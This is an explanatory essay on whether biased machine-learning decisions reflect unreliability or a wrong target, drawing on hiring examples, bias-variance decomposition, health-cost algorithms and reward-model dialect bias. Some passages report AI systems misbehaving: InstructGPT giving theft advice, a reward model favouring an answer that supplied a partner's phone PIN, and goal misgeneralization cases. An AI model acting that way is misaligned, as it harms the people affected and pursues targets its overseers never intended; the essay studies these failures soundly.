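# Is biased model behaviour a reliability failure or a specification failure?

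## What would it mean for a biased model to be unreliable, or to have the wrong target?

Companies and public bodies use machine-learning models to sort job applications, grade essays and moderate online comments. Some of these models treat people differently by race, sex or dialect although nothing in the task calls for it. One common explanation is that such a model is unreliable, meaning that it has the right target but its errors happen to fall more heavily on some people than on others. The other is that the model does exactly what its makers asked, but they asked for the wrong thing. Both explanations can fit the same figures, as an invented example shows.

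Suppose a company uses a language model to screen job applications. Three hundred people apply from each of two groups, A and B, and 240 in each group could do the job. The model advances 240 people from group A (80%) and 180 from group B (60%). *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), a report from the US standards agency NIST, cites a federal guideline under which a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Group B's rate is three quarters of group A's. It could be that low for any of four reasons.

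The model may make random errors on group B. Suppose it judges group A without error, but each answer on a group B application has a one-in-three chance of being wrong and can change if the company resubmits the application. On a typical pass, the model then advances 160 of group B's 240 able applicants and 20 of the 60 others, for a total of 180. The errors do not cancel out, because group B has four times as many able applicants as others.

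Steady errors would give the same total. Perhaps many people in group B trained at colleges that hardly appear in the model's training data, so the model cannot estimate what their certificates are worth. It again rejects 80 able people and advances 20 who are not, but they are the same people on every pass.

Alternatively, the company may have trained the model to predict whom its own recruiters would advance, when those recruiters had always held group B to a higher standard. A model that reproduces their standard perfectly advances 180 able people from group B and rejects 60 who are just as able.

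In the last version, the company had given every past applicant a month's trial and trained the model on who could do the work, so the labels were correct. But in those years nearly everyone who could do the work also had an unbroken employment history, and the model learned to select for that instead. Among the new applicants, 240 in group A and 180 in group B have an unbroken history.

### Two senses of "bias"

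All four models show group bias, meaning a difference in how a model treats people or texts linked to different social groups that the task does not justify. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC leave out that last condition. They define bias as a "systematic difference in the treatment of certain objects, people, or groups", which would also cover turning away people who cannot do the job. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024), which quotes that definition, traces part of the confusion in the field to authors who use "bias" and "unfairness" interchangeably. In everyday speech, according to *Defining bias in AI-systems* (2025), the word can suggest bigotry or just a strong liking. In the screening example, we assume that the two groups are equally able, so the task does not justify treating them differently. In real hiring, people often dispute whether the task justifies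 the difference.

Statisticians use "bias" differently. *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (2022) gives the textbook definition, which is the difference between the expected value of an estimate and the true value. For a model, statistical bias is the gap between its average or most common answer and the correct answer. This definition doesn't involve groups, so a bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy for everybody has a statistical bias but no group bias. Variance is how much a model's answers scatter around its own average or most common answer, whether or not that answer is correct. A model's error is made up of statistical bias, variance and outcome noise, which is unpredictability in the outcome that no model using the same inputs could remove. For example, two applicants may send in identical files, but one of them falls ill in the first month.

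A model can have group bias without statistical bias. In the case where the model's answers vary between passes, each able applicant in group B gets a yes on about two passes out of three, and the group's other applicants get a no, so the most common answer is right for everyone. For a yes-or-no decision, this error is all variance. The company still turns away about 80 able people from group B each time it runs the screen.

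The model that copied the recruiters is harder to describe, because its statistical bias depends on what counts as correct. The bias is zero when measured against the recruiters' standard, but when measured against ability, the model is wrong about 60 people, all of them in group B. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split the errors of AI models into statistical bias and variance, and note that bias has a meaning only relative to a target. So a rejected applicant and an engineer who tests the model against the company's records can disagree about whether it is biased without either making a mistake. The overall quality of the records wouldn't alert the engineer, because the recruiters' standard agrees with ability for 540 of the 600 applicants (90%), which looks respectable.

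*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) uses "statistical bias" only for a mismatch between the training sample and the world as it is. It contrasts this with "societal bias", where the data are accurate but record arrangements that the decision-maker would not want to continue. Schwartz and colleagues consider the statistical sense of bias too narrow to convey the risks of a biased system. They also summarise the distinction in US law between disparate treatment, which means treating a person less favourably because of a protected trait, and disparate impact, which means a neutral-looking policy disproportionately harms a group. The legal terms are limited in a different way for an engineer, because the screening gap could count as disparate impact whichever of the four causes produced it.

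### Repeatable and right

A person's ability to do a job is a construct, a quality that a score should capture but that nobody observes directly. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought two ways of judging such scores, reliability and validity, from the social sciences into the study of fair algorithms. A measurement is reliable if similar inputs, perhaps at different times, give similar outputs. It is valid if it captures the construct and not something else. They liken reliability to precision in statistics, the inverse of variance, and validity to the absence of statistical bias.

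Their example of poor reliability is a respected New York teacher with over 26 years' experience, who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a model that rated teachers by changes in their pupils' test results. Teaching ability does not move like that. The opposite fault is a tape measure with its first two centimetres missing, which repeats beautifully and is wrong every time. Averaging many readings helps with a shaky hand and does nothing for the tape. Worse, the error may differ by group, as it would if a researcher took heights from dating profiles on which men exaggerate more than women. (Psychometricians have their own tests for scores that work differently in different groups, measurement invariance and differential item functioning.)

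Engineers use "reliability" more broadly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides the reliability of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions, into four parts: consistency across repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety in the narrow sense of limiting the damage a failure does. The paper measures consistency on a single task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of repeated attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

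In the screening example, the formula gives about 0.11 for a group B applicant on whom the model's answers scatter, since the model is right two times in three. The model that copies the recruiters always rejects 60 able people, and the formula gives it a perfect 1 for each of them, so consistency is not evidence that an answer is right. Accuracy is not evidence of consistency either, because the model with scattered answers and the model that cannot interpret certificates both get about 200 of the 300 decisions on group B right. Rabanser and colleagues likewise note that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails randomly at the same rate.

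### Intended, written and displayed targets

People who work on AI safety tend to sort failures by where in the system they arise. *Safe Machine Learning*, a workshop description from the machine-learning conference ICLR, credits Ortega and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind with the three-part scheme of specification, robustness and assurance. Arnold and Toner (2021) describe the corresponding failures in *AI Accidents*. In a robustness failure, abnormal or unexpected inputs make the system malfunction. In a specification failure, the system pursues something subtly different from what its designer or operator intended. In an assurance failure, people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs.

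If nobody at the company compares advancement rates by group, that is an assurance failure. It explains why the gap lasts for years but not how it arose, so finding the cause still means looking for a reliability or specification failure.

Specification means conveying to a system what its designers want it to do. Rudner and Toner's *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (2021) distinguishes three levels. The ideal specification (the intended target) is what the designer has in mind, such as a robot that moves a mug across a room quickly and without breaking anything. The design specification (the written target) is what the designer builds in, such as a formula that penalises slowness and putting the mug in the wrong place. The revealed specification (the displayed target) is what the robot actually does.

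Their real-world case resembles the screening example. Amazon developed a tool that rated résumés from one to five stars, and trained it on the résumés of people the company had hired before. The intended target was high ratings for strong candidates, but the written target was high ratings for résumés like those of past hires. The tool gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". It is unclear how much Amazon used the tool in practice.

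Not every difference between the intended and the written target does harm. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, give a usable test. If the written score is the intended score multiplied by a positive constant and shifted by a fixed amount, it ranks every option in the same order, so the difference is harmless. The written target is defective when some course of action that scores best on it is unacceptable by the intended standard. The recruiters' old standard fails that test, because the model that matches it perfectly rejects 60 able people from one group. Checking a model only against its written target will not expose such a defect. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses a separate term, validation, for checking whether the developer built the right system.

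### Three kinds of failure

The three targets can differ in two places. In a specification failure, the written target (the label, reward or written rule that the developers gave the model) departs from what they intended. If the written target is sound but the displayed one still differs from it, the failure may be one of reliability or of learning. In a reliability failure, the model has learned the right target but carries it out inconsistently, or less accurately for some cases. In a learning failure, training has produced a model that consistently follows a different target.

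| Cause of the gap | Is the written target sound? | What the model does | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered answers | Yes | Selects for ability, unsteadily | Reliability |
| Poorer accuracy for group B | Yes | Selects for ability, with steady errors on unfamiliar certificates | Reliability |
| Recruiters' past decisions | No | Matches the recruiters' standard | Specification |
| Sound rule never learned | Yes | Selects for unbroken employment | Learning |

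A reliability failure in this sense can be repeatable, as the second row shows. That makes it hard to tell from a learning failure, since both produce consistent errors even when the target is sound. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) call a goal misgeneralized only if the model has the capabilities that the intended task requires in the new situation, but its behaviour fits some other goal. As a provisional test of capability, they ask whether a little further tuning would get the model to do the task well. By this criterion, a model that cannot interpret a certificate lacks a capability, while one that could recognise ability but selects for unbroken employment has learned the wrong goal. One of their hypothetical cases is an assistant that learned, before the COVID-19 pandemic, to book restaurant tables whenever its user wanted to see friends, and that keeps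 competently booking them after she asks for video calls. The distinction is still not sharp, because "a little tuning" is a matter of degree.

The older three-part scheme has no settled place for learning failure. Shah and colleagues put it under robustness. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021), also from DeepMind, treats bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations as misspecification, because it counts almost everything a designer supplies, even the training algorithm, as part of the specification. On that reading, nearly any bias would be a specification failure, and the term would no longer distinguish much. A narrower reading, which limits the specification to the label, reward or rule, fits how people already classify the clearer cases. Kenton and colleagues list uneven performance across speaker groups separately from misspecification. Arnold and Toner describe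 an imaginary skin-cancer app, trained mainly on data from northern Europe, that misses cancers on dark skin, and they class it under robustness.

Behaviour alone may not show which kind of failure has occurred. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, which still gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Perhaps it had learned to be informative even when that was harmful, since few of its training questions were harmful. But OpenAI had told the people who rated answers to put helpfulness first during training, and they may have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the written target was at fault. One of the model's developers guessed that the ratings had been inconsistent, and the published answer fits all three explanations.

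### Why the diagnosis matters

The two kinds of failure need different fixes. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, illustrate this with a story about two colleagues. An engineer finds that her smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces because it was trained on too few pictures of women, and she reduces the problem by collecting more. Her co-worker's model, trained on human ratings of job candidates to predict their suitability, underrates women. He also collects more data on women, but it doesn't help, because his data already included plenty of women and the ratings themselves were wrong.

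In the screening example, more correctly labelled applications from group B would help the model that cannot interpret certificates. The model that copied the recruiters' standard needs different labels, because more applications with the recruiters' verdicts attached would only teach it the same standard again. The model that selects for unbroken employment already has correct labels but lacks examples that separate that rule from the intended one, especially able people with a gap in their careers. Shah and colleagues observe that, with such failures in general, it is hard to foresee before deployment which kinds of variety will matter. Putting each application to the model many times and taking the majority answer would help only when the answers vary from run to run.

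A mistaken diagnosis can make the problem worse. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that when the written target is defective, pursuing it more reliably can reinforce the defect. Suppose the model had copied the recruiters' standard but its decisions also varied a little, so that a few of the 60 able people got through by luck on each pass. A company that noticed only the variation and corrected it by majority vote would reject all 60 every time.

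## Why might biased output be a form of unreliability?

A model can treat two groups differently even when nobody gave it a prejudiced target. It learns from a limited sample of past cases, and a different sample from the same source would have produced a slightly different model. If the sample contains few people from one group, or if that group's members vary more among themselves, the model's answers about them depend more on which cases happened to be sampled. On this view, group bias is ordinary error that happens to affect some groups more than others, and ordinary engineering can reduce it.

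Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, expressed the idea mathematically. They objected to the practice of constraining a model until its error rates match across groups, because this often makes it less accurate, which can do serious harm in medicine or criminal justice. They proposed first finding out where the errors come from.

### Splitting the gap

Imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh random sample of past cases. For any one person, the usual answer is the one that most of these models give. The best possible answer is the one that a perfect model would give if it had only the same inputs. Statistical bias, in this scheme, is 1 if the usual answer differs from the best possible one and 0 if it doesn't. Variance is the share of the models that depart from the usual answer. Outcome noise is the chance that the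 real outcome differs from the best possible answer. Averaged over everyone in a group, these add up to the group's error rate:

error = outcome noise + statistical bias + variance

Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives the gap between them:

gap = difference in outcome noise + difference in statistical bias + difference in variance

An invented example shows why the split matters. A company tests a screening model on 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. All 200 can do the job and there is no outcome noise, so every rejection is an error. In group A, every retrained model accepts the same 80 applicants. The other 20 are borderline, and each is rejected by one model in four. On average, a model therefore rejects five people in group A, an error rate of 5%.

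The 13% error rate in group B could have two causes. Group B may have more borderline applicants, 52 instead of 20, of whom an average model rejects 13. Or it may have 20 borderline applicants, like group A, plus eight applicants whom every model rejects.

| | Outcome noise | Statistical bias | Variance | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5% |
| Group B with 52 borderline applicants | 0 | 0 | 13 | 13% |
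| Group B with eight people always rejected | 0 | 8 | 5 | 13% |

The gap is 8 points either way, but the repairs differ. If group B has 52 borderline applicants, the company should collect more training cases from group B, because a model's answers depend less on which cases happened to be sampled as the sample grows. A majority vote among many retrained models would also work, since the most common answer for each applicant is correct. If every model instead rejects the same eight people, the vote corrects the five borderline errors in each group but leaves those eight rejections, so the gap is still 8 points. Chen and colleagues trace a difference in statistical bias to a type of model that is too rigid to fit both groups. For instance, a model that gives fixed credit for each year of experience will misjudge a group whose skills level off early. The company then needs a more flexible model,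 because more cases of the same kind will not correct the error.

When outcome noise differs between groups, closing the gap in error rates calls for new information about people, such as a work sample as well as a résumé. Chen and colleagues prove that no model can close the gap with the existing inputs unless it gives some people worse predictions than those inputs allow. Many methods that force error rates to match do this by adding errors for the group that is easier to predict.

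### When scatter lowers the error

In yes-or-no decisions, variance can reduce error. If one model in four accepted each of the eight able people whom every model now rejects, the usual answer would still be wrong, but any model that gave a different answer would be right, because there is only one other answer. On average, a model would then reject six of the eight. Group B's error rate would fall from 13% to 11%, and the gap would narrow to 6 points.

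The decomposition handles this by adding variance where the usual answer matches the best possible one and subtracting it where it does not. Group B now has 8 points of statistical bias, plus 5 points of variance from the borderline applicants, minus 2 points from the eight whose usual answer is not the best one, for a total of 11. Outcome noise is also weighted, by 2*q* − 1, where *q* is the share of models that give the best possible answer. If the models split evenly, the weight is zero, because half of the answers will be wrong whatever the outcome. For predictions of a quantity, such as a salary, with errors squared, statistical bias, variance and noise are added without either correction.

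The sign rule creates a problem for using the variance term as a measure of reliability. In the last example, the term fell from 5 to 3 even though the number of people whose result depended on luck rose from 20 to 28.

### What more data achieved

Chen and colleagues tried their method on 32,561 US census records, using a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The model missed 45% of the high earners among women and 39% among men. When they increased the training set from 1,000 records to 10,000, the gap in missed high earners shrank by 40%. They had not changed the target or imposed a fairness rule, so this is direct evidence that part of a group gap can come from having too few training records.

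Error tends to fall with the number of training cases *n* along a curve of the form *αn*^(−*β*) + *δ*, where the floor *δ* consists of outcome noise and whatever statistical bias persists with unlimited data. From the fitted curves, Chen and colleagues estimated that unlimited data of the same kind would still leave gaps between men and women of about 4 points in missed high earners and about 8 points in people wrongly classed as high earners. Outcome noise may account for some of these gaps. By one method, an estimated 10% to 19% of men's results could not be predicted from the recorded facts, compared with 4% to 7% of women's.

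They also predicted deaths in intensive care from the notes on 25,879 patients, and the size of an ethnic group was a poor guide to the model's accuracy for it. The model was most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the sample, while white patients made up 71%. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. The paper treats this range as a reason to collect data on more cancer patients, or more information about each one.

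Error is harder to break down in practice than in the invented table. An engineer can measure variance by retraining the model on resampled data, but statistical bias and outcome noise are hard to separate when a model has many inputs. Without extra assumptions about the data, no estimate of outcome noise is guaranteed to approach the true value as the sample grows.

### Decisions that depend on the training sample

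In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023), Cooper, Lee and colleagues asked how much of the reported group bias was variance. They first trained 100 models on different subsamples of COMPAS, a US dataset on reoffending often used in fairness research. All 100 models predicted that one person would reoffend, but only half predicted it for another. A court that used one of these models at random would in effect decide the second person's case by a coin toss.

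Their measure, self-consistency, is the probability that two models trained on different samples give a person the same answer. If *B* models give *B*₀ noes and *B*₁ yeses, self-consistency equals 1 − 2*B*₀*B*₁ / (*B*(*B* − 1)). With many models, it ranges from 0.5 when they split evenly to 1 when they all agree. In the screening example, a borderline applicant whom three in four models accept would score about 0.63.

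In the main experiments, they usually trained 101 models for each task. On COMPAS, about half of the people scored below 0.7, a score that corresponds to a split of roughly 82 models to 19. Nearly a quarter scored close to 0.5. The arbitrariness was almost equal across racial groups. On Old Adult, an older set of census income data, most people scored above 0.9, but predictions were more arbitrary for men than for women.

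Cooper and colleagues then compared error rates across the whole collection of models instead of picking one or a few. Most of the benchmarks were close to fair without a fairness method, and Old Adult was one of two exceptions. On COMPAS, the rate at which simple models wrongly predicted reoffending differed between white and non-white people by an average of 2.1 percentage points, far less than much of the earlier literature had reported. They concluded that many published findings of unfairness resulted from which few models the researchers happened to train.

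This strongly supports the unreliability view, but although the bias varies between possible models, it is steady in the one an organisation installs. Single models in these experiments had very different error rates for different groups, and a court or a bank normally uses a single model. Its group bias may be an accident of the training sample, and a second model might have disadvantaged the other group instead. Even so, the people it is used to judge face the same gap in error rates every day until someone replaces it.

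The extent of the problem also varies. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) found that the predictions of many equally accurate models may overlap so much that individual decisions are far less arbitrary than a worst-case analysis suggests.

### Scatter within one language model

Few users of a large language model could retrain it, but they can ask it the same question again. In their "Hot Mess" study of January 2026, Hägele and colleagues measured how models' answers vary when questions are repeated. They kept each model fixed and collected at least 30 answers per question, using a new random seed each time. For multiple-choice questions, they also changed the worked examples in the prompt. They then calculated the share of total error due to variance. A share of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a share of 1 means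 all of its error comes from variation between its answers.

Variance's share of the error describes the kind of error, not the amount. In the table above, variance accounts for all of the error in group A and, when group B has 52 borderline applicants, all of the error there too, although group B's error rate is more than twice as high. When eight people in group B are always rejected, variance's share of that group's error is 5/13, or 0.38.

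The study covered science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about attitudes relevant to AI risk. It tested reasoning models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, which write out intermediate steps before answering. In every setting, the variance share rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Models usually reason longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question. The longer half of these answers had a clearly higher variance share than the shorter half, while accuracy was about the same.

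Hägele and colleagues call the link between scattered errors and long tasks their most robust finding, and the link with model size inconsistent. In the Qwen3 family, which ranges up to 32 billion parameters, errors on easy questions became less scattered as the models grew. Errors on the hardest questions stayed as scattered or became more so, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment with small models trained to imitate a step-by-step optimisation procedure, larger models reduced statistical bias faster than variance.

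If the same pattern held for decisions about people, a model's errors would depend more on luck when it reasons at length about a job application. The study did not test this, because none of its tasks compared social groups. The researchers chose tasks with clear correct answers and believed that the training targets were not meaningfully wrong. They further divide statistical bias into how far the model departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what people intended. Where the objective is poor, they expect the second part to account for most of the error as models become more capable, since the rest shrinks. Hiring and grading often have disputed targets, so for those uses the study gives as much reason to worry about specification as about reliability.

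Critics have questioned how much the numbers mean even for the tasks in the study. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, RobertM objected to calling the variance share "incoherence", because a model with tiny variance and even tinier statistical bias would count as highly incoherent although it hardly ever errs. RobertM also read most of the results on model size as showing that larger models had the same scatter or less, and argued that consistent errors caused by a lack of ability differ from a consistent inclination to do the wrong thing. This last point applies to group bias, because the variance share can be the same whether a model cannot interpret unfamiliar certificates or has learned to select for something other than ability.

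In the comments under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the study's team conceded that the term had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications, and it revised its blog post. One of the study's authors defended the result on task length there as extremely robust and maintained that greater intelligence had not consistently reduced the scatter.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* disputes the explanation for why longer answers vary more. On many questions, a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the answer options than a short one can. The extra variation would then come from how the questions are built, whichever model was answering. The comparison within each question does not rule this out, so the correlation holds but its cause is uncertain.

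### Scatter and group bias side by side

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) comes closest to making such a comparison for group bias in language models. Two language models, instructed to preserve every fact, rewrote US consumers' complaints about financial companies in 36 styles that suggested writers of different ages, locations, education and social status. Three AI systems then decided whether each complaint deserved no action, a non-monetary remedy or money.

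On 1,000 complaints held back for the final test, the rate of monetary remedies differed between the groups by at most half a percentage point. But two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, depending on the system. One system reports probabilities for the three remedies, which let Priest break down the variation among versions of a complaint. About 1.6% of it came from effects of the writer's apparent identity that appeared with both rewriting models. Most of the rest came from which model did the rewriting, the particular wording, the order of the options and random noise.

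For a person making one complaint, then, chance differences in phrasing mattered more than the group that the phrasing suggested. Still, styles suggesting an older, college-educated or higher-status writer received slightly more generous treatment, and this pattern held up on new complaints. Some rewrites did change the facts. Two other language models, acting as auditors, flagged changes that could affect the remedy in 3.3% and 11.7% of the cases they checked. The instability persisted among rewrites that neither auditor had flagged.

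Some models also answer less consistently than others. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated a set of questions involving combinations of identities 20 times. Llama 3 averaged 73% consistency, lower than any other model tested, and accounted for 72% of the cases in which a model's consistency on a question fell below 90%. Unreliability is therefore a more plausible explanation for a biased answer from Llama 3 than for the same answer from one of the other models.

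Instability can also follow a pattern. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) used 14.8 million prompts and found that the size and even the direction of group differences changed with the cue, such as a name, used to signal the group. The paper attributes this partly to other features of language that accompany each cue. Repeating a prompt and averaging the answers would not remove these differences, because the model would be responding consistently to the wording.

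### Is arbitrary treatment a wrong in itself?

If scatter fell equally on every group, there would be no group bias, but an able person who lost a job to bad luck might still have a complaint. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter from a textbook on fairness in machine learning, defends that complaint. It argues that people who are alike in the relevant ways are entitled to similar decisions, and that they cannot plan their lives around decisions that change from one occasion to the next. It also argues that deciding a serious matter arbitrarily shows a lack of respect for the people affected.

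The chapter credits Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman with separating two meanings of "arbitrary". A decision may be arbitrary because it is inconsistent, or because it follows a consistent rule with no good basis, as when a coach always picks runners by the colour of their sneakers. A single trained model can turn the first kind of arbitrariness into the second, because it applies chance patterns in its training sample to everyone it evaluates.

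An arbitrary decision arguably does not always wrong the person it affects. Many people think a lottery among qualified applicants is fair, although it treats equals differently. A private employer arguably has a duty not to discriminate against applicants by race, but it is harder to see why it would owe them an efficient search for the best worker. An applicant rejected under one employer's poor screening rule can apply to another employer that uses a different rule. On this argument, people are wronged when they are shut out of a whole area of life without justification, and arbitrariness matters because it removes the justification.

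In the screening example, a borderline applicant's chance of being rejected everywhere depends heavily on whether employers share a model. A randomly chosen model has a one-in-four chance of rejecting such an applicant. If ten employers each train their own model on an independent sample, the chance that all ten reject this person is about one in a million, but if they all buy the same trained model, it is one in four. With 52 borderline applicants in group B and 20 in group A, a shared model would on average cause all ten employers to reject 13 able people from group B and five from group A. Variation between runs of a fixed language model is less damaging in this respect, because each employer's request gives the applicant a fresh chance.

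*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "systemic exclusion rate" for the proportion of applicants whom every employer screens out. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) provides figures from employers that used models from one vendor, pymetrics. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten, and the overall pattern differed from what independent decisions would produce. The figure measures shared rejection rather than shared error, because it does not show how many of those people could have done the jobs. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) adds that correlated biases in language models lead to unequal rates of systemic exclusion.

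Sources disagree about how much other opportunities matter. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a survey of research on equally accurate models that disagree, considers arbitrariness most serious where people have no equivalent alternative, as in law or medicine. By contrast, the textbook chapter implies that a chance to try elsewhere may do little to weaken the demand for a good reason. The survey also warns that arbitrariness can affect underrepresented groups most, which would make it a form of group bias too. But Cooper and colleagues rarely found this pattern, and in Old Adult, men faced more arbitrariness.

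### When the label is wrong

All of these error calculations need a correct answer for comparison, which in practice is usually the recorded label. Chen and colleagues state that their work does not cover historical bias in labels, which is a serious limitation.

In the earlier screening example, the model that copied the recruiters' stricter standard for group B shows no gap when measured against their decisions. Suppose the company replaces it with a model that advances everyone who can do the job. By the same measure, the new model is wrong about nobody in group A and about 60 of the 300 applicants in group B, all able people whom the recruiters would have rejected. The decomposition attributes this 20-point gap entirely to statistical bias. An engineer who trusted the labels would therefore try to fix the model that treats the groups equally.

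Self-consistency avoids part of this difficulty because it compares models with each other and needs no labels. But as Cooper and colleagues point out, a set of models can agree perfectly and all be wrong. Their finding that most benchmarks are close to fair depends on labels, because it is based on error rates. It means that the models' predictions differed from the records about equally often for each group, which could be true even if the records were prejudiced.

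It is also hard to identify the cause of an improvement when the amount of data and the quality of the labels increase together. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, an algorithm labelled a much larger set of outcomes after release from prison, so the developers did not have to rely on proxy labels or outdated data. Differences in error rates between groups fell. The larger number of cases may have reduced variance, or the new labels may have brought the target closer to what the developers wanted to predict.

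## Why might biased output come from the wrong target?

If a label disadvantages a group, a model that predicts the label perfectly will disadvantage that group too. On this view, some of the most harmful models accurately predict the label their makers chose, and the harm comes from that choice.

The standard can go wrong when a developer picks a label for past cases, when raters compare a model's answers during training, or when a company writes down in plain language how its models should behave. Even when all three are sound, training can leave a model following some other rule.

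### Cost in place of illness

The best-known example of a wrong label comes from health care. US health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such algorithm, which affected millions of patients. Among patients with the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, judging by signs of uncontrolled illness.

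The health systems wanted to find patients in need, but the algorithm predicted what each patient's care would cost. Sicker people usually cost more, but Black patients had less access to care, and health systems spent less on them at the same level of illness. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* estimates that removing the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

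Suppose doctors could count illness in points, and each point led to $1,000 of care for a white patient but only $700 for a Black patient. If a programme accepts everyone with a predicted cost of at least $7,000, white patients qualify with 7 points of illness, while Black patients need 10. Even if the algorithm predicted every bill to the dollar, with no statistical bias, variance or noise for either group, the 3-point difference would remain.

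In this example, cost within each group is illness multiplied by a positive constant. That is harmless by Sienicki and Sienicki's test, because the sickest patients in each group still rank first. A developer who checked whether sicker patients had higher scores would therefore find that they did. The harm arises only when the programme compares patients from different groups, because the constant differs between them.

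Obermeyer and colleagues found that the algorithm did its stated job, predicting costs, about equally well for Black and white patients. Those with the same score went on to have similar costs, regardless of race. If the bias had come from having too few records of Black patients, the algorithm should have misjudged their costs.

### A measure and its construct

Drawing on cases like this one, Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms discussed in research on fair algorithms result directly from a mismatch between a construct, such as medical need, and the way someone chose to measure it. A developer has to infer the construct from something observable, and the inference rests on assumptions. In the health-care case, the assumption was that spending follows illness in the same way for everyone. If the developers had written it down, a doctor could have told them it was false.

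Their framework divides validity into seven dimensions. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, summarises several of them. Cost does well on convergent validity because it correlates with other measures of the same construct, so a developer who checked only this dimension would have approved the label. It does badly on content validity, which requires a measure to capture every relevant aspect of the construct, because it leaves out untreated illness. It also has a problem with discriminant validity, because it varies partly with access to care, which is a different construct.

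Many harms, but not all, come from the wrong target. The smile detector in Suresh and Guttag's example had a sound label but was trained on too few pictures of women. The framework also gives less guidance when people disagree about the construct itself. Jacobs and Wallach regard fairness as a contested construct, and its rival criteria can conflict.

### How raters' choices become a target

For a language model, the label for a good answer often comes from people. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers to a prompt. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) describes the score as a proxy for a construct such as helpfulness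 or safety.

Developers usually assume that a rater picks the first of two answers with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)))

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two answers' scores. Training looks for the scores that make the raters' recorded choices most probable. Suppose two answers have the same content, but one is in standard American English and the other in African American English, a variety with its own grammar and pronunciation. If raters choose the standard version 73% of the time, the best-fitting scores are one point apart, although the answers are equally helpful. Further training then pushes the language model towards standard English. The reward model has predicted its raters correctly, so this would be a specification failure.

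Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models for a bias of this kind. They took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and converted them into African American English with rules that speakers of the dialect had checked. After the conversion, all 17 models picked the better answer less often, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model scored a refusal higher when the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in standard English, but scored an answer that supplied a PIN higher when the prompt read "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

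Lower accuracy of this sort suggests a reliability failure more than a wrong target. Mire and colleagues suggest that it arises partly because preference data contain little African American English. They then ran a more direct test, comparing the scores of the same text in both dialects. All 17 models scored the standard version higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations.

However, that result came from converted text, which can sound unnatural. On 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, six models scored standard English higher, nine scored African American English higher, and two showed no clear difference. The models may therefore have scored the converted text lower partly because of its odd phrasing. The human-written pairs are also an imperfect test, because most were tweets with no prompt, and reward models normally score answers to questions.

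The study also held the prompt fixed and changed only the dialect of the answer. Even when the prompt was in African American English, every model scored the standard English answer higher. This comparison matters most for training because it shows which of the two answers the language model would learn to give. It is less clear that the preference is wrong, since Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English found a chatbot that used their dialect less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

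It is also unclear whether this target came from the raters. If the preference data contain little African American English, raters can rarely have compared the two dialects, and the reward models must have extrapolated from other comparisons. The bias would then be a learning failure, unless raters marked down related features that they saw more often, such as informality. *Rejected Dialects* did not measure raters' own preferences between the dialects, so it cannot settle the question.

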